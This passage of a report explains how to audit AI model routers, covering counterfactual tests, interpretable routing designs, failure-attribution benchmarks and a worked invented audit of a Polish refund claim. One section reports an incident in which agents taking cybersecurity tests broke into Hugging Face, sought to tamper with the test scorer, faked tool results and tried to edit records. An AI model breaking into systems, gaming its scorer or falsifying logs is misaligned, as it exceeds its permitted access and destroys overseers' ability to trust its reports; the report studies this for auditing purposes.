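| "The message was short" | large | small | large | 2 of 3 |
| "The message was in Polish" | small | large | large | 2 of 3 |
| "Refund claims go to the small model" | small | small | small | 2 of 3 |
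| "It was short, and it was in Polish; either was enough" | small | small | large | 3 of 3 |

Three messages are far too few for a firm conclusion, so the auditor would want many versions of each kind. The auditor also needs to separate features that usually occur together. Otherwise an explanation based on a customer's Polish address could fit the router's choices as well as one based on her language, and the auditor could accept the wrong one. Rudin attributes this mistake to ProPublica.

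After running these tests, the auditor may no longer need the original explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues found that when the question is specific, running the model many times can work better than complex attribution methods. Bordt and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to test a system's decisions than its explanations. The auditor can still use LIME or a router's written reason for ideas about what to test.

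## Routers built so that the record contains the reason

An operator can avoid some of this testing by choosing a router whose calculations people can follow. Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and researchers have recently built routers on the same principle. These routers differ in how much of the calculation from request to chosen model an auditor can read.

### Topaz, a router that stores its arithmetic

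Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, describe Topaz, a router that picks a model for each step of a multi-step process from the developer's description of that step. Their example is a customer-support process with six steps, one of which calculates refunds.

It begins by turning public benchmark results into a profile of each model across eight skills, such as logical reasoning, tool use and summarisation. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads a description of each benchmark and divides a weight of 1 among the skills it measures. For a benchmark of function calling, it gave 0.70 to tool use and 0.15 each to logic and instruction following. A model's score for a skill is a weighted average of its results, each expressed as a share of the best candidate's result:

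- *C* = sum of (result × the skill's weight in that benchmark) / sum of those weights

Gemini 3 Flash also profiles each step. It divides a weight of 1 among the skills the step needs (*R*) and rates the step's complexity (*k*) and its quality sensitivity (*q*, how much a mistake would matter) from 0 to 1. The developer can change *q*, and sets one cost sensitivity (*c*) for the whole process. Topaz then calculates how well each model meets the step's needs:

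- match = sum over the skills of *R* × min(1, 0.2*C* / (*k* × *R*))

The "min" means that a model gets no extra credit for exceeding a need. The researchers set the factor of 0.2 by hand because, without it, most models fully met most needs and Topaz couldn't distinguish between them.

For the cost penalty, Topaz works out each model's average price per token for the step's mix of input and output. It rescales these prices so that the cheapest model gets 0 and the most expensive gets 1. It picks the model with the highest score:

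- score = *q*(1 − *c*) × match − *c*(1 − *q*) × penalty

A floor of 0.01 keeps either bracket from reaching zero.

Suppose a step needs logic and tool use equally, has a complexity of 0.36, and uses as many input tokens as output tokens. The developer has set *c* to 0.5. Each skill then has a required level of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. In the published profiles, Mistral Small 3.1 scores 0.578 for logic and 0.544 for tool use. After the correction, these come to 64% and 60% of the required level, for a match of 0.62. Gemini 3 Pro exceeds both requirements and gets a match of 1. It costs an average of $7.00 per million tokens, compared with $0.20 for Mistral and $15.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, so its penalty is (7.00 − 0.20) / (15.00 − 0.20) = 0.46.

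| Model | Match | Penalty | Score at *q* = 0.5 | Score at *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.00 | **0.156** | 0.187 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.135 | **0.208** |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.113 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

The router picks Mistral at a quality sensitivity of 0.5 and Gemini at 0.6. The models' scores are equal at about 0.55, which is where the choice switches. An auditor can work this out from the log with a calculator, whereas finding the switch point for the retailer's classifier would take many replays.

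### Checking Topaz's numbers and its summary

Topaz logs the settings, every model's match and penalty, and the winning scores. Gemini 3 Flash then summarizes the log in three or four sentences for the developer. The logged numbers reflect the actual decision logic. Okamoto and colleagues argue that the summaries do too because they come from real scores, but Gemini writes them after the decision, and a language model can misdescribe the numbers it is given. The prompt also bars formulas, variables and raw numbers from the summary, so the developer can't check it without opening the log.

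One of the published summaries is misleading in this way. With cost sensitivity at zero, Topaz picked Gemini 3 Pro to classify tickets, and the reason given in the summary is that Gemini "fully satisfied the required skill sets". The other four models did too, according to the detailed results. All five tied on 0.650, and Topaz broke the tie by comparing their matches without the cap at 1. That reason is true of every candidate, so it can't explain why Gemini won.

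A log can contain errors, but storing the arithmetic lets readers find them. For the step that searches a knowledge base, the paper reports a cost penalty of 0.154 for Gemini, but the prices and token counts it lists give 0.466. The published figure would fit a Claude Opus price about three times the listed one, which would make every other model look cheaper by comparison. The error changes the result at a cost sensitivity of 0.5, where Gemini beat Mistral by 0.235 to 0.225. With the recalculated penalty, Mistral wins by 0.225 to 0.165.

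The names of the skills also need checking. Only one of the ten benchmarks contributes to "summarisation": SearchArena, where people vote on answers that draw on web searches. A claim in a summary that Mistral was good enough at summarising is therefore based on those votes.

If the retailer replaced its classifier with Topaz, it could tell the customer behind claim 4417 for certain that nothing in her message, including its language, had affected the choice of model. Topaz would assign one model to the step that drafts refund rulings, and every refund claim would go to that model until someone changed the settings or profiles. She might still get a worse ruling than an English speaker, because none of Topaz's eight skills concerns languages, so a model that handles Polish badly would lose no points for it.

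Topaz can also plan a whole process within a fixed budget, so the model it chooses for one step depends partly on what the other steps cost. In the support example, it assigned the fault-diagnosis step Llama 4 Maverick when the budget was $5 per 1,000 runs, Gemini at $50 and Claude Opus at $100, although the step itself hadn't changed.

### Routesplain, a router that sees only readable concepts

Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Routesplain*, built a router that does read each query. It has two stages:

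1. A classifier takes the query's embedding and predicts a set of concepts: the task, subject area, programming language, natural language, code libraries and complexity.
2. Another classifier receives only these concepts and rates how suitable each model is.

The query can affect the choice only through the concepts, which the operator can log and edit. The researchers trained the two stages separately and used true concept labels to train the second, so it could not learn to read a hidden code in the first stage's predictions.

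The researchers tested Routesplain on 38,685 examples from eight software tasks, including writing code, repairing it and answering computer science questions in 29 languages. Sixteen models attempted the examples. When cost was ignored, Routesplain chose a model that answered correctly 62.27% of the time, compared with 63.46% for an ordinary neural network that chose a model directly from the embedding. Across 20 settings for the importance of cost, the ordinary network was significantly better at three, Routesplain was significantly better at one, and the rest showed no clear difference. The abstract's claim that Routesplain "equals or surpasses all black-box baselines" is therefore slightly overstated.

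Because the concepts were readable, the researchers could look for the router's weakest point by replacing one group of predicted concepts at a time with the true labels and measuring the effect on accuracy. Using the true complexity labels raised accuracy by 4.05 percentage points, to 66.32%, while correcting any other group made almost no difference. An operator with this result knows to improve the complexity estimate first.

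But no operator could achieve that gain in live use. Štorek and colleagues define complexity as the share of models that failed on the query, and they calculate it separately for reasoning models and others. The true labels therefore contain some information about which models succeeded, which nobody can know before the models answer.

In another experiment, the researchers took 1,000 artificial sets of concepts for each of five pairs of programming languages, such as PHP and Rust, and changed only the language. The edit raised the probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language by 37 percentage points. This is good evidence that the second stage responds sensibly to the programming language, but it doesn't test the first stage, because the artificial concepts didn't come from any query.

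The second stage is also a small neural network, so it contains no rule a person could read. An auditor can change "PHP" to "Rust" and see the choice change, but has to test for other effects the same way.

A record that names the language would be especially useful for claim 4417, and Routesplain identified natural languages almost perfectly. The experiments also suggest that a router can benefit from considering language. When cost mattered a lot, removing the natural-language concepts lowered accuracy by 1.27 points. The researchers explain that expensive models handle most languages well, while cheap ones struggle with some. A router that detects that a claim is in Polish could therefore send it to a better model.

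### A router that counts patterns in the text

Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding with 128 regular expressions, which are text patterns that a program can search for. One counts digits, and another counts capitalised words.

To find useful patterns, the researchers started with 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the internal activity of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the features into 128 groups, putting together those that tended to be active on the same documents. For each group, Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of the features and proposed three regular expressions. After receiving data on how closely each expression's counts tracked the group's activity across 13,394 documents, it proposed three more. The researchers kept the best of the six.

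In use, the router counts the matches for all 128 patterns without running Gemma or the autoencoder. It passes the counts to an ensemble of 100 to 300 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether there are more than 12 digits. The ensemble predicts every model's score, and the router picks the model with the highest score.

The router averaged 76.43% accuracy on four benchmarks, against 76.41% for the best router with a neural encoder. It typically took 2.2 milliseconds to make a choice on a CPU, while a router with a small neural encoder took 19.5 milliseconds on a GPU. But its slowest 1% of choices took at least 37.1 milliseconds, compared with 25.8 for the neural router.

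Rewording a query can change the surface patterns that the router counts. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the test queries with misspellings, synonyms, new sentence structures or different wording throughout, the router's average accuracy fell by 0.81 points to 75.62%, still the highest of all the routers tested. Some embedding-based routers lost less accuracy but had started lower. An auditor can't conclude from this that a reworded claim will take the same route, because average accuracy can stay level while many individual choices change.

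The main advantage of this design is that a person can find problems by reading the patterns. The pattern "word_ct", for example, counts runs of at least two unaccented lower-case letters that form a complete word. In the English sentence "please refund the money for my kettle", it counts all seven words. In the Polish equivalent, "proszę o zwrot pieniędzy za czajnik", it counts only three of six, because it skips the one-letter word and the two words containing "ę". A router with this pattern could therefore treat a Polish message as shorter than it is. Whether that changes any choices depends on the trees, but an auditor would know what to test before running any replays.

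The example also shows that a pattern's name is only a label. Anyone who read "word_ct: 3" in a log would assume the message had three words.

The patterns have other limits as explanations. The researchers told Claude not to use ordinary English content words, so no pattern can test for a word like "refund". Some patterns are also duplicates. Five of the 128 count capitalised words in exactly the same way, and three count digits. An attribution tool could split the credit for capitalised words among the five, making each look unimportant.

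The ensemble is also hard to follow, because a person can read each question in a tree but can't keep track of 300 trees at once. Using a single decision tree instead reduced accuracy from 76.43% to 75.17%.

### The step that still needs explaining

In each of these routers, an auditor can follow part of the calculation but then has to ask where its inputs came from. With Topaz, the auditor can show that raising the quality sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.6 moves a step from Mistral to Gemini, but a language model chose the sensitivity. The model also writes a one-sentence rationale for the skill weights and the ratings, but like any stated reason, it may not reflect what produced the numbers.

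Topaz's ratings are also relative, because it prompts the language model to score each step's complexity against the other steps. If the retailer adds a difficult new step, the rating for refunds could fall and Topaz could assign them to a cheaper model, even though refund claims are no easier than before. The decision log should therefore record which version of the profiles was in use.

Still, Topaz leaves far less to explain than a classifier that scores every message afresh. The support process has six steps, so a person can read all the weights and ratings in an afternoon, correct them and sign an approval before the system handles any customer messages. The numbers then have a design reason and a person responsible for them, regardless of why the language model suggested them.

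Routesplain's first stage predicts concepts for every new query, so nobody can approve them in advance. That stage is as opaque as the retailer's present classifier. In Agrawal and Gupta's LLMRank, the opaque stage comes last, when a neural network uses readable features to make the choice.

An opaque first stage can hide an influence that the edited record seems to rule out. Suppose the retailer had built a router like Routesplain for refund claims, and an auditor tested claim 4417 in two ways. The values are invented.

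| Test | Recorded language | Predicted complexity | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | Polish | 0.20 | small model |
| Change only the recorded language | English | 0.20 | small model |
| Translate the message itself | English | 0.45 | large model |

The translation shows that language affected the routing. The first stage rated the claim as simpler when it was in Polish, and the low rating sent it to the small model. "The claim was simple" would accurately describe the second stage but mislead the customer. The edit suggests that language made no difference because editing a concept skips the stage that predicted it, so auditors should run both tests.

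None of the three papers reports testing its explanations on developers, auditors or customers, so it is also unclear how much the explanations help people. In a simple test based on Topaz's error, researchers could put a wrong price in the settings, give some developers the written summary and others the stored scores, and count how many in each group find the error. Even a readable summary would be worse than the scores if it kept developers from finding the error.

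### What a readable router costs

The measured losses in accuracy are small:

| Design | What a person can follow | What stays opaque | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz | The formula and every score | How a language model set the weights and ratings | Not measured |
| Routesplain | The concepts it routes on | How it predicts and combines them | 1.19 points with cost ignored; usually none otherwise |
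| Patterns with many trees | The patterns and their counts | How hundreds of trees combine them | None |
| Patterns with one tree | The patterns and the path to a choice | Why training produced that tree | 1.26 points |

These losses look larger when compared with what routing adds. On the benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used, the ensemble of trees beats the best single model by 2.93 points and the single tree beats it by 1.67, so using the single tree to get a fully readable path gives up more than 40% of the gain from routing. Routesplain gives up less than 13%, because its router gained far more over the best single model.

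Opaque routers often differ from one another in accuracy by no more than a readable router differs from an opaque one. *The Routing Plateau* found no significant differences in accuracy among its five leading methods, and on all five of its benchmarks at least half of the configurations tested came close to the best result. An operator who rejects a readable router for one more point of accuracy may not see that gain on their own traffic.

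All of these results come from benchmarks, mostly of exam questions and programming tasks, so the retailer should measure the loss on its own claims. It could also include a table of rules in the comparison. Suppose the table sends warranty claims and any claim in Polish to the large model and everything else to the small one. Reviewers check the rulings on 1,000 old claims and find 890 correct with the classifier and 880 with the table. On 40 of the claims, only one of the two routes leads to a correct ruling, the classifier's in 25 cases and the table's in 15. The *z*-score is (25 − 15) / √40 ≈ 1.6, so the retailer has no good evidence that the classifier is better.

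A rule table is enough when the operator's records already contain what should determine the route, such as the amount, the product or the customer's language. It is also the best choice where the law requires specific reasons and a person's credit or job depends on the result. It works less well when the important information is in free text. A concept-based router makes sense there if the operator can name the concepts in advance, label enough examples to train on and regularly check the predictions against the messages. Labelling will probably cost more than computing, since Routesplain retrains in about a minute on one graphics chip.

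An opaque router is easier to defend when a bad choice does little harm and affects nobody outside the company, as when it picks a model to summarise internal meeting notes. The operator should still store the inputs and versions needed for a replay. If the retailer later used that router for refund claims, it would need those records to answer the first complaint.

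## Auditing a process with many routed steps

Claim 4417 went through three routing decisions, but an agent working on a research or programming task can take more than a hundred steps, many of which involve a new choice of model, tool or agent. These choices become harder to explain as a run gets longer, because each one affects the next router's input.

Suppose the invented retailer adds a longer process for disputed claims. An agent summarises the customer's message in English, and a classifier later uses the summary to pick a model. An auditor who tests only the classifier will find that the customer's language has no effect, since every summary is in English. But the agent may write shorter summaries of Polish messages, and the classifier may give short summaries low scores. The auditor can find this influence only by changing the original message and rerunning every later step.

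### How missing reasons add up

Suppose an auditor can establish the causal reason for 90% of routing decisions. If the gaps were independent of each other, the chance of explaining every decision in a run would be 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each decision:

- three decisions: 0.9³ ≈ 73%
- twenty decisions: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Gaps are rarely independent in practice, because one missing record can affect many decisions. If twelve of the twenty decisions used a model version that the provider has since withdrawn, the auditor can't replay any of the twelve. Suppose each decision can be explained in 90% of runs. The auditor can then fully explain 90% of runs of any length if the gaps all fall in the same runs, but only 70% of runs with three decisions, and possibly none with ten or more, if the gaps fall in different runs.

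The average also does not show differences between routers. If eighteen of the twenty decisions in each run follow written rules and the other two go through a model that nobody can replay, the auditor can explain 90% of decisions but not a single complete run. An operator that reports "we can explain 90% of our routing" should therefore also count and report the share of runs in which it can explain every decision, rather than estimate that share by multiplying percentages.

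### When several companies hold the records

A long run may also involve several companies. The retailer might run the orchestration layer, buy models from two providers and use a payment company's agent to send refunds. Each company keeps its own logs and sets its own retention period. If the payment company doesn't store the retailer's request identifier, an auditor has to match entries by time and amount, which fails when two customers request 38-euro refunds in the same minute.

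The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* in June 2026. The guidelines cover companies that supply orchestration layers. They call for an independent assessment, at least once a year, of whole workflows, the data passing through them and the risks of depending on other services. The auditor checks whether the assessment included connected third-party models and whether the assessors are independent of the companies that supply the components.

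Several of the checks would help with a routing audit:

- whether the provider keeps audit evidence in a consistent, traceable format
- whether it counts fallbacks and labels its measurements by component
- whether it tracks changes to the orchestration code and has a second person review them
- whether contracts pass the provider's obligations on to its suppliers
- whether past incidents or simulations show that switching models works securely

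These checks make it more likely that the records exist and that an auditor can combine them, but they don't guarantee an explanation for any one choice. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, so two auditors could reasonably differ on how much evidence from a supplier is enough.

The retailer should agree on shared identifiers and access to logs before it connects a new supplier. By the time a complaint arrives, the supplier may have deleted its records or may have no contractual duty to hand them over.

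### Finding the step that failed

Auditors rarely need to explain all twenty decisions in a run. They can start with the ones that affected the result. When a run fails, failure attribution aims to find these decisions by identifying the agent and the step responsible.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by imagining a correction. Let τ be the run and *Z*(τ) its result, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Let τ′ be the same run after someone replaces agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* with a correct action. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones adjust to the correction. The mistake is a decisive error if:

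- *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. Suppose a model drafts a refusal based on a refund rule that doesn't exist, and an agent meant to catch such errors approves it. The draft is the decisive step under the 2025 definition, but under the 2026 definition it is the approval, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Auditors who name a responsible step should state which definition they used.

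If an auditor applies the 2026 definition literally, every failure in a deterministic system counts as inevitable from the first step, because the same input can lead to only one outcome. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by also considering each component's role, such as whether it was supposed to catch earlier mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions that required web searches, files and other tools. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

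The researchers tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The table shows the share of failures for which each method found the right agent or step. The model wasn't given the correct answer to the original question, which an auditor often wouldn't have either.

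| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, which had at most ten steps, a random guess found the decisive step more often than any of the three methods. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. The paper's headline results, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, are averages over both kinds of log and over tests with and without the correct answer. The agent result comes from reading the whole log at once and the step result from reading it step by step, which were the best methods for each task.

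All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the long logs, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. An operator could use such a method to decide which agent to repair first, but it would be too unreliable to explain the failure behind a single customer's complaint.

### What has improved since 2025

Better records make failures considerably easier to attribute. Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three agent systems. Its traces include the agents' inputs, prompts, tools and settings, and it provides a working copy of each system for replays.

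An AI agent that could search these full traces found the responsible agent in 65.9% of failures and the decisive step in 30.3%. When the traces lacked the inputs and settings, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues describe the gain for steps as 76%, which is correct as a ratio but amounts to about 13 percentage points. Letting the searching agent rerun parts of the system to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In all these tests, it had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, it found the decisive step in 26.1% of failures from the traces alone and in 27.6% with reruns.

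Newer models are also better at this than GPT-4o. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4% of short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of long ones. The percentages suggest that the long test set had only 28 logs, in which case Claude Opus 4.8's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The newer models may also have seen parts of the dataset in training, because it has been public since 2025.

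Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to identify the failed step. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, a probe found the step in 47.6% of short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". However, the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. The probe may have picked up patterns in this dataset that the model never used.

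They also tried to get the models to use this information in their answers. Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text it draws on, focused on the failed step, while others strongly influenced its written answer. The researchers fed the step chosen by the first group into the second, a technique they call grafting. This improved step accuracy over the best prompting method in all 14 combinations of model and log type, and Qwen 7B reached 30.2% on short logs. But grafting requires access to the model's internals, and GPT-5.6 Terra did better with an ordinary prompt.

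*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports much higher accuracy with a much simpler model. The model represents each step by its words and short strings of characters. During training, it learns which features distinguish the step that experts marked as decisive from the other steps in the same run. For a new run, it scores every step, picks the one with the highest score and uses that step's text to classify the type of error.

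| Test | Decisive steps found |
|---|---|
| 6,257 failures with deliberately inserted errors | 90.9% |
| The same failures, with each agent framework tested only after training on the others | 55.0% |
| 126 natural failures from Who&When | 37.5% |
| 218 natural failures from TraceElephant | 27.1% |

An auditor should give most weight to the last two rows, because mistakes in a real system arise naturally. Inserted errors may be easier to find because of how they are written. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and left out the original task, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the errors, which suggests it doesn't depend much on what a step is about.

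The second row gives eight agent frameworks equal weight. Weighting every run equally instead gives 49.0%, slightly worse than the 49.4% from always blaming the last step. An operator with an unusual system would therefore need to train on its own labelled failures.

Another trained method had a similar drop. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reported finding 63.3% of faulty steps on a dataset called TracerTraj. When Duan and colleagues retrained that model on TraceElephant, it found 18.8%.

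RecordRoute is more useful for narrowing a search. On the natural failures from Who&When, its three highest-ranked steps included the decisive one 77.8% of the time. A person could read those three first, and the rest of the log only if none of them explains the failure.

### Why the work went to the agent that failed

Finding the failed step doesn't explain why the router sent the work there. Chen and colleagues' formal description of a run keeps the two apart. At each step *t*:

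- *a*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁): the router *g* picks an agent based on the history so far
- *x*ₜ = φ(*h*ₜ₋₁): the system builds that agent's input from the same history
- *y*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ): the agent produces an output from its input

Failure attribution identifies the decisive step and the agent that acted in it. The agent's mistake is in *y*ₜ, but the reason for choosing that agent is in *g*, which failure attribution doesn't examine. For claim 4417, a perfect method might identify the draft ruling as the decisive step and the small model as the agent. The retailer would then know which model made the mistake but not why the classifier chose that model.

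A routing decision can be the decisive step if the log records it separately. For example, an attribution method could trace a run's failure to the router's choice of the small model. That would show that the choice mattered, but the auditor would still need a counterfactual test to find out what in the claim led the router to make it.

Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures in TraceElephant, sometimes by choosing an unsuitable agent. These errors can be hard to find because their effects may appear only many steps later. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs four specialist agents, attribution was correct for 8% of decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An auditor who suspects the routing should check the early choices first, even if an automated tool attributes the failure to a later step.

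### A record too large to read

Investigators may also have to infer reasons from more text than they can read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of three outside researchers, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. Like routing auditors, the researchers had to work out reasons from a record of actions, although the decisions they studied were about joining the attack, not routing.

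Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a post of the same name that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let them speak to staff. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all their data came from a single week. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI set these terms and that the hacking had gone on for two months.

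About 1,200 agents took part in the wider cheating, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators analysed these agents' written reasoning and found that their most common stated aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. In July, The Decoder had reported OpenAI's account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The two motives would need different fixes, because hiding the solutions wouldn't stop an agent that wants to manipulate the scorer.

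Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because they considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They didn't notice the model lying, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

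If an analyst tends to believe what agents write about themselves, its mistakes will all be in the same direction and won't average out over hundreds of agents. An analyst whose mistakes are random can still identify the most common reason correctly, much as Zhang and colleagues' methods identified which agent was most often at fault.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked, although the ones investigators saw were obviously tests. Agents also tried to edit past records, but the investigators didn't see any succeed in changing the original source of the transcripts.

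The investigators had better evidence of which reason the agents stated most often for joining than of whether it caused them to join. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, and the investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had trained the agents. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how any motives arose from training and deployment.

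An auditor who uses a language model to read routing logs should have people check a random sample of its conclusions. If they check 100 and find 8 errors, the overall error rate is probably between 4% and 15%. The checkers should work from the original records without seeing the model's conclusions, since a fluent account could persuade them too.

### The completed audit of claim 4417

For each decision on claim 4417, the auditor asks what the router chose, which rule applied, what caused the choice, what reason the system stated, and why the retailer designed it that way. The evidence and results below are invented.

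In Decision 1, a language model chose a specialist agent.

| Question | Answered? | Evidence | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Yes | Decision log and trace, which agree | "The router chose the refund agent over the delivery and warranty agents." |
| Applied rule | Yes | Stored prompt, version 5 | "The prompt told the model to pick the agent that best matched the request." |
| Causal reason | No | None, because the provider has withdrawn the model version | "Reason not established. Nobody can rerun the model that made this choice." |
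| Stated reason | Yes | Stored output | "Before naming the agent, the model wrote 'customer asks for money back'. Nobody has tested whether this led to the choice." |
| Design reason | Yes | Dated design note, interview with its writer | "The retailer uses separate agents because each type of claim has its own policy." |

The auditor can report that the refund agent was the right one for this claim, which anyone can confirm by reading the customer's message, but not what led the model to choose it. The model's output gave the customer's request for money back as the reason, which sounds sensible. The newer version of the model also picked the refund agent in all 20 replays, but those replays tested a different model. The original might have picked the refund agent because it came first in the prompt's list.

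"Reason not established" also differs from "no reason" and "not applicable". It means the choice had a cause but the auditor couldn't identify it. The report should say what was missing so that the retailer can fix it. Here, the retailer should stop using a moving alias for this model and arrange to test important routing choices before the provider withdraws a version.

In Decision 2, a trained classifier chose between a small and a large model. The retailer had kept the message, the classifier and the settings, so the auditor could run counterfactual tests with 20 messages for each kind of alteration.

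| Message | Average score | Sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, replayed 20 times | 0.31 | 0 of 20 |
| Reworded, still short and in Polish | 0.32 | 0 of 20 |
| Longer, in Polish | 0.41 | 0 of 20 |
| Short, in English | 0.43 | 1 of 20 |
| Longer, in English | 0.53 | 18 of 20 |

These results support the following findings:

| Question | Answered? | Evidence | Wording of the finding |
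|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Yes | Decision log, trace and the provider's bill | "The router chose the small model. The large model was available, and no fallback occurred." |
| Applied rule | Yes | Configuration 23, which matches the approved settings | "Claims that score 0.50 or more go to the large model. This claim scored 0.31." |
| Causal reason | Yes | Replays and altered messages | "The message was short and in Polish. Either was enough to send it to the small model in nearly every test. Changing both sent it to the large model in 18 of 20." |
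| Stated reason | Not applicable | The classifier's code | "The classifier doesn't write reasons." |
| Design reason | Yes | Signed approval of the threshold, waiver for the missing Polish test | "The retailer wanted to spend less on easy claims. It approved the classifier before testing it in Polish." |

The causal finding gives the number of tests because the result varied. It doesn't include a phrase such as "the router judged the claim to be simple" because the tests measured what changed the score, not what the score meant. It also applies only to this claim. To find out whether the classifier treats Polish customers differently in general, the auditor would have to run similar tests on a random sample of claims.

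In Decision 3, a fixed rule chose between an automatic ruling and a human reviewer.

| Question | Answered? | Evidence | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Yes | Decision log and delivery record | "The system sent the ruling automatically, without human review." |
| Applied rule | Yes | Code and configuration 23 | "Claims up to 100 euros receive an automatic ruling." |
| Causal reason | Yes | The original message and the code, run with other amounts | "The claim was for 38 euros. The same claim for 101 euros would have gone to a reviewer." |
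| Stated reason | Yes | A template in the code | "The log says 'amount within automatic limit'. The code confirms this." |
| Design reason | Yes | Approval dated before the claim, signed by the head of customer service | "The retailer set the limit because it expected reviews of smaller claims to cost more than they saved. The audit did not check this estimate." |

The auditor read the customer's message to confirm the amount, because a model had extracted it.

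The auditor still had to find out whether the routing affected the ruling. A reviewer who reads Polish decided that the customer was entitled to the refund. The auditor then gave the original claim to the stored version of each model 20 times. The small model refused the refund in 19 runs and the large model in 3. The report can therefore say that the small model's ruling was wrong and that the large model would probably have granted the refund. It should say "probably" because the large model sometimes refused too.

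Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a failure-attribution tool would be right to name the small model's draft as the decisive error. The tests of Decision 2 add the reason the small model received the claim, and Decision 3 explains why no person saw the mistake before the customer did.

The full report should go to the retailer's engineers and, if one asks, a regulator. The customer needs a shorter explanation and her refund. The retailer could write to her:

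"We wrongly refused your refund of 38 euros and have now paid it. A small AI model made the decision, and nobody reviewed it because the claim was under 100 euros. Our software chose that model because your message was short and in Polish. Either reason alone was enough, so a longer message in Polish would probably have gone to the same model. In our tests, a larger model usually granted the refund."
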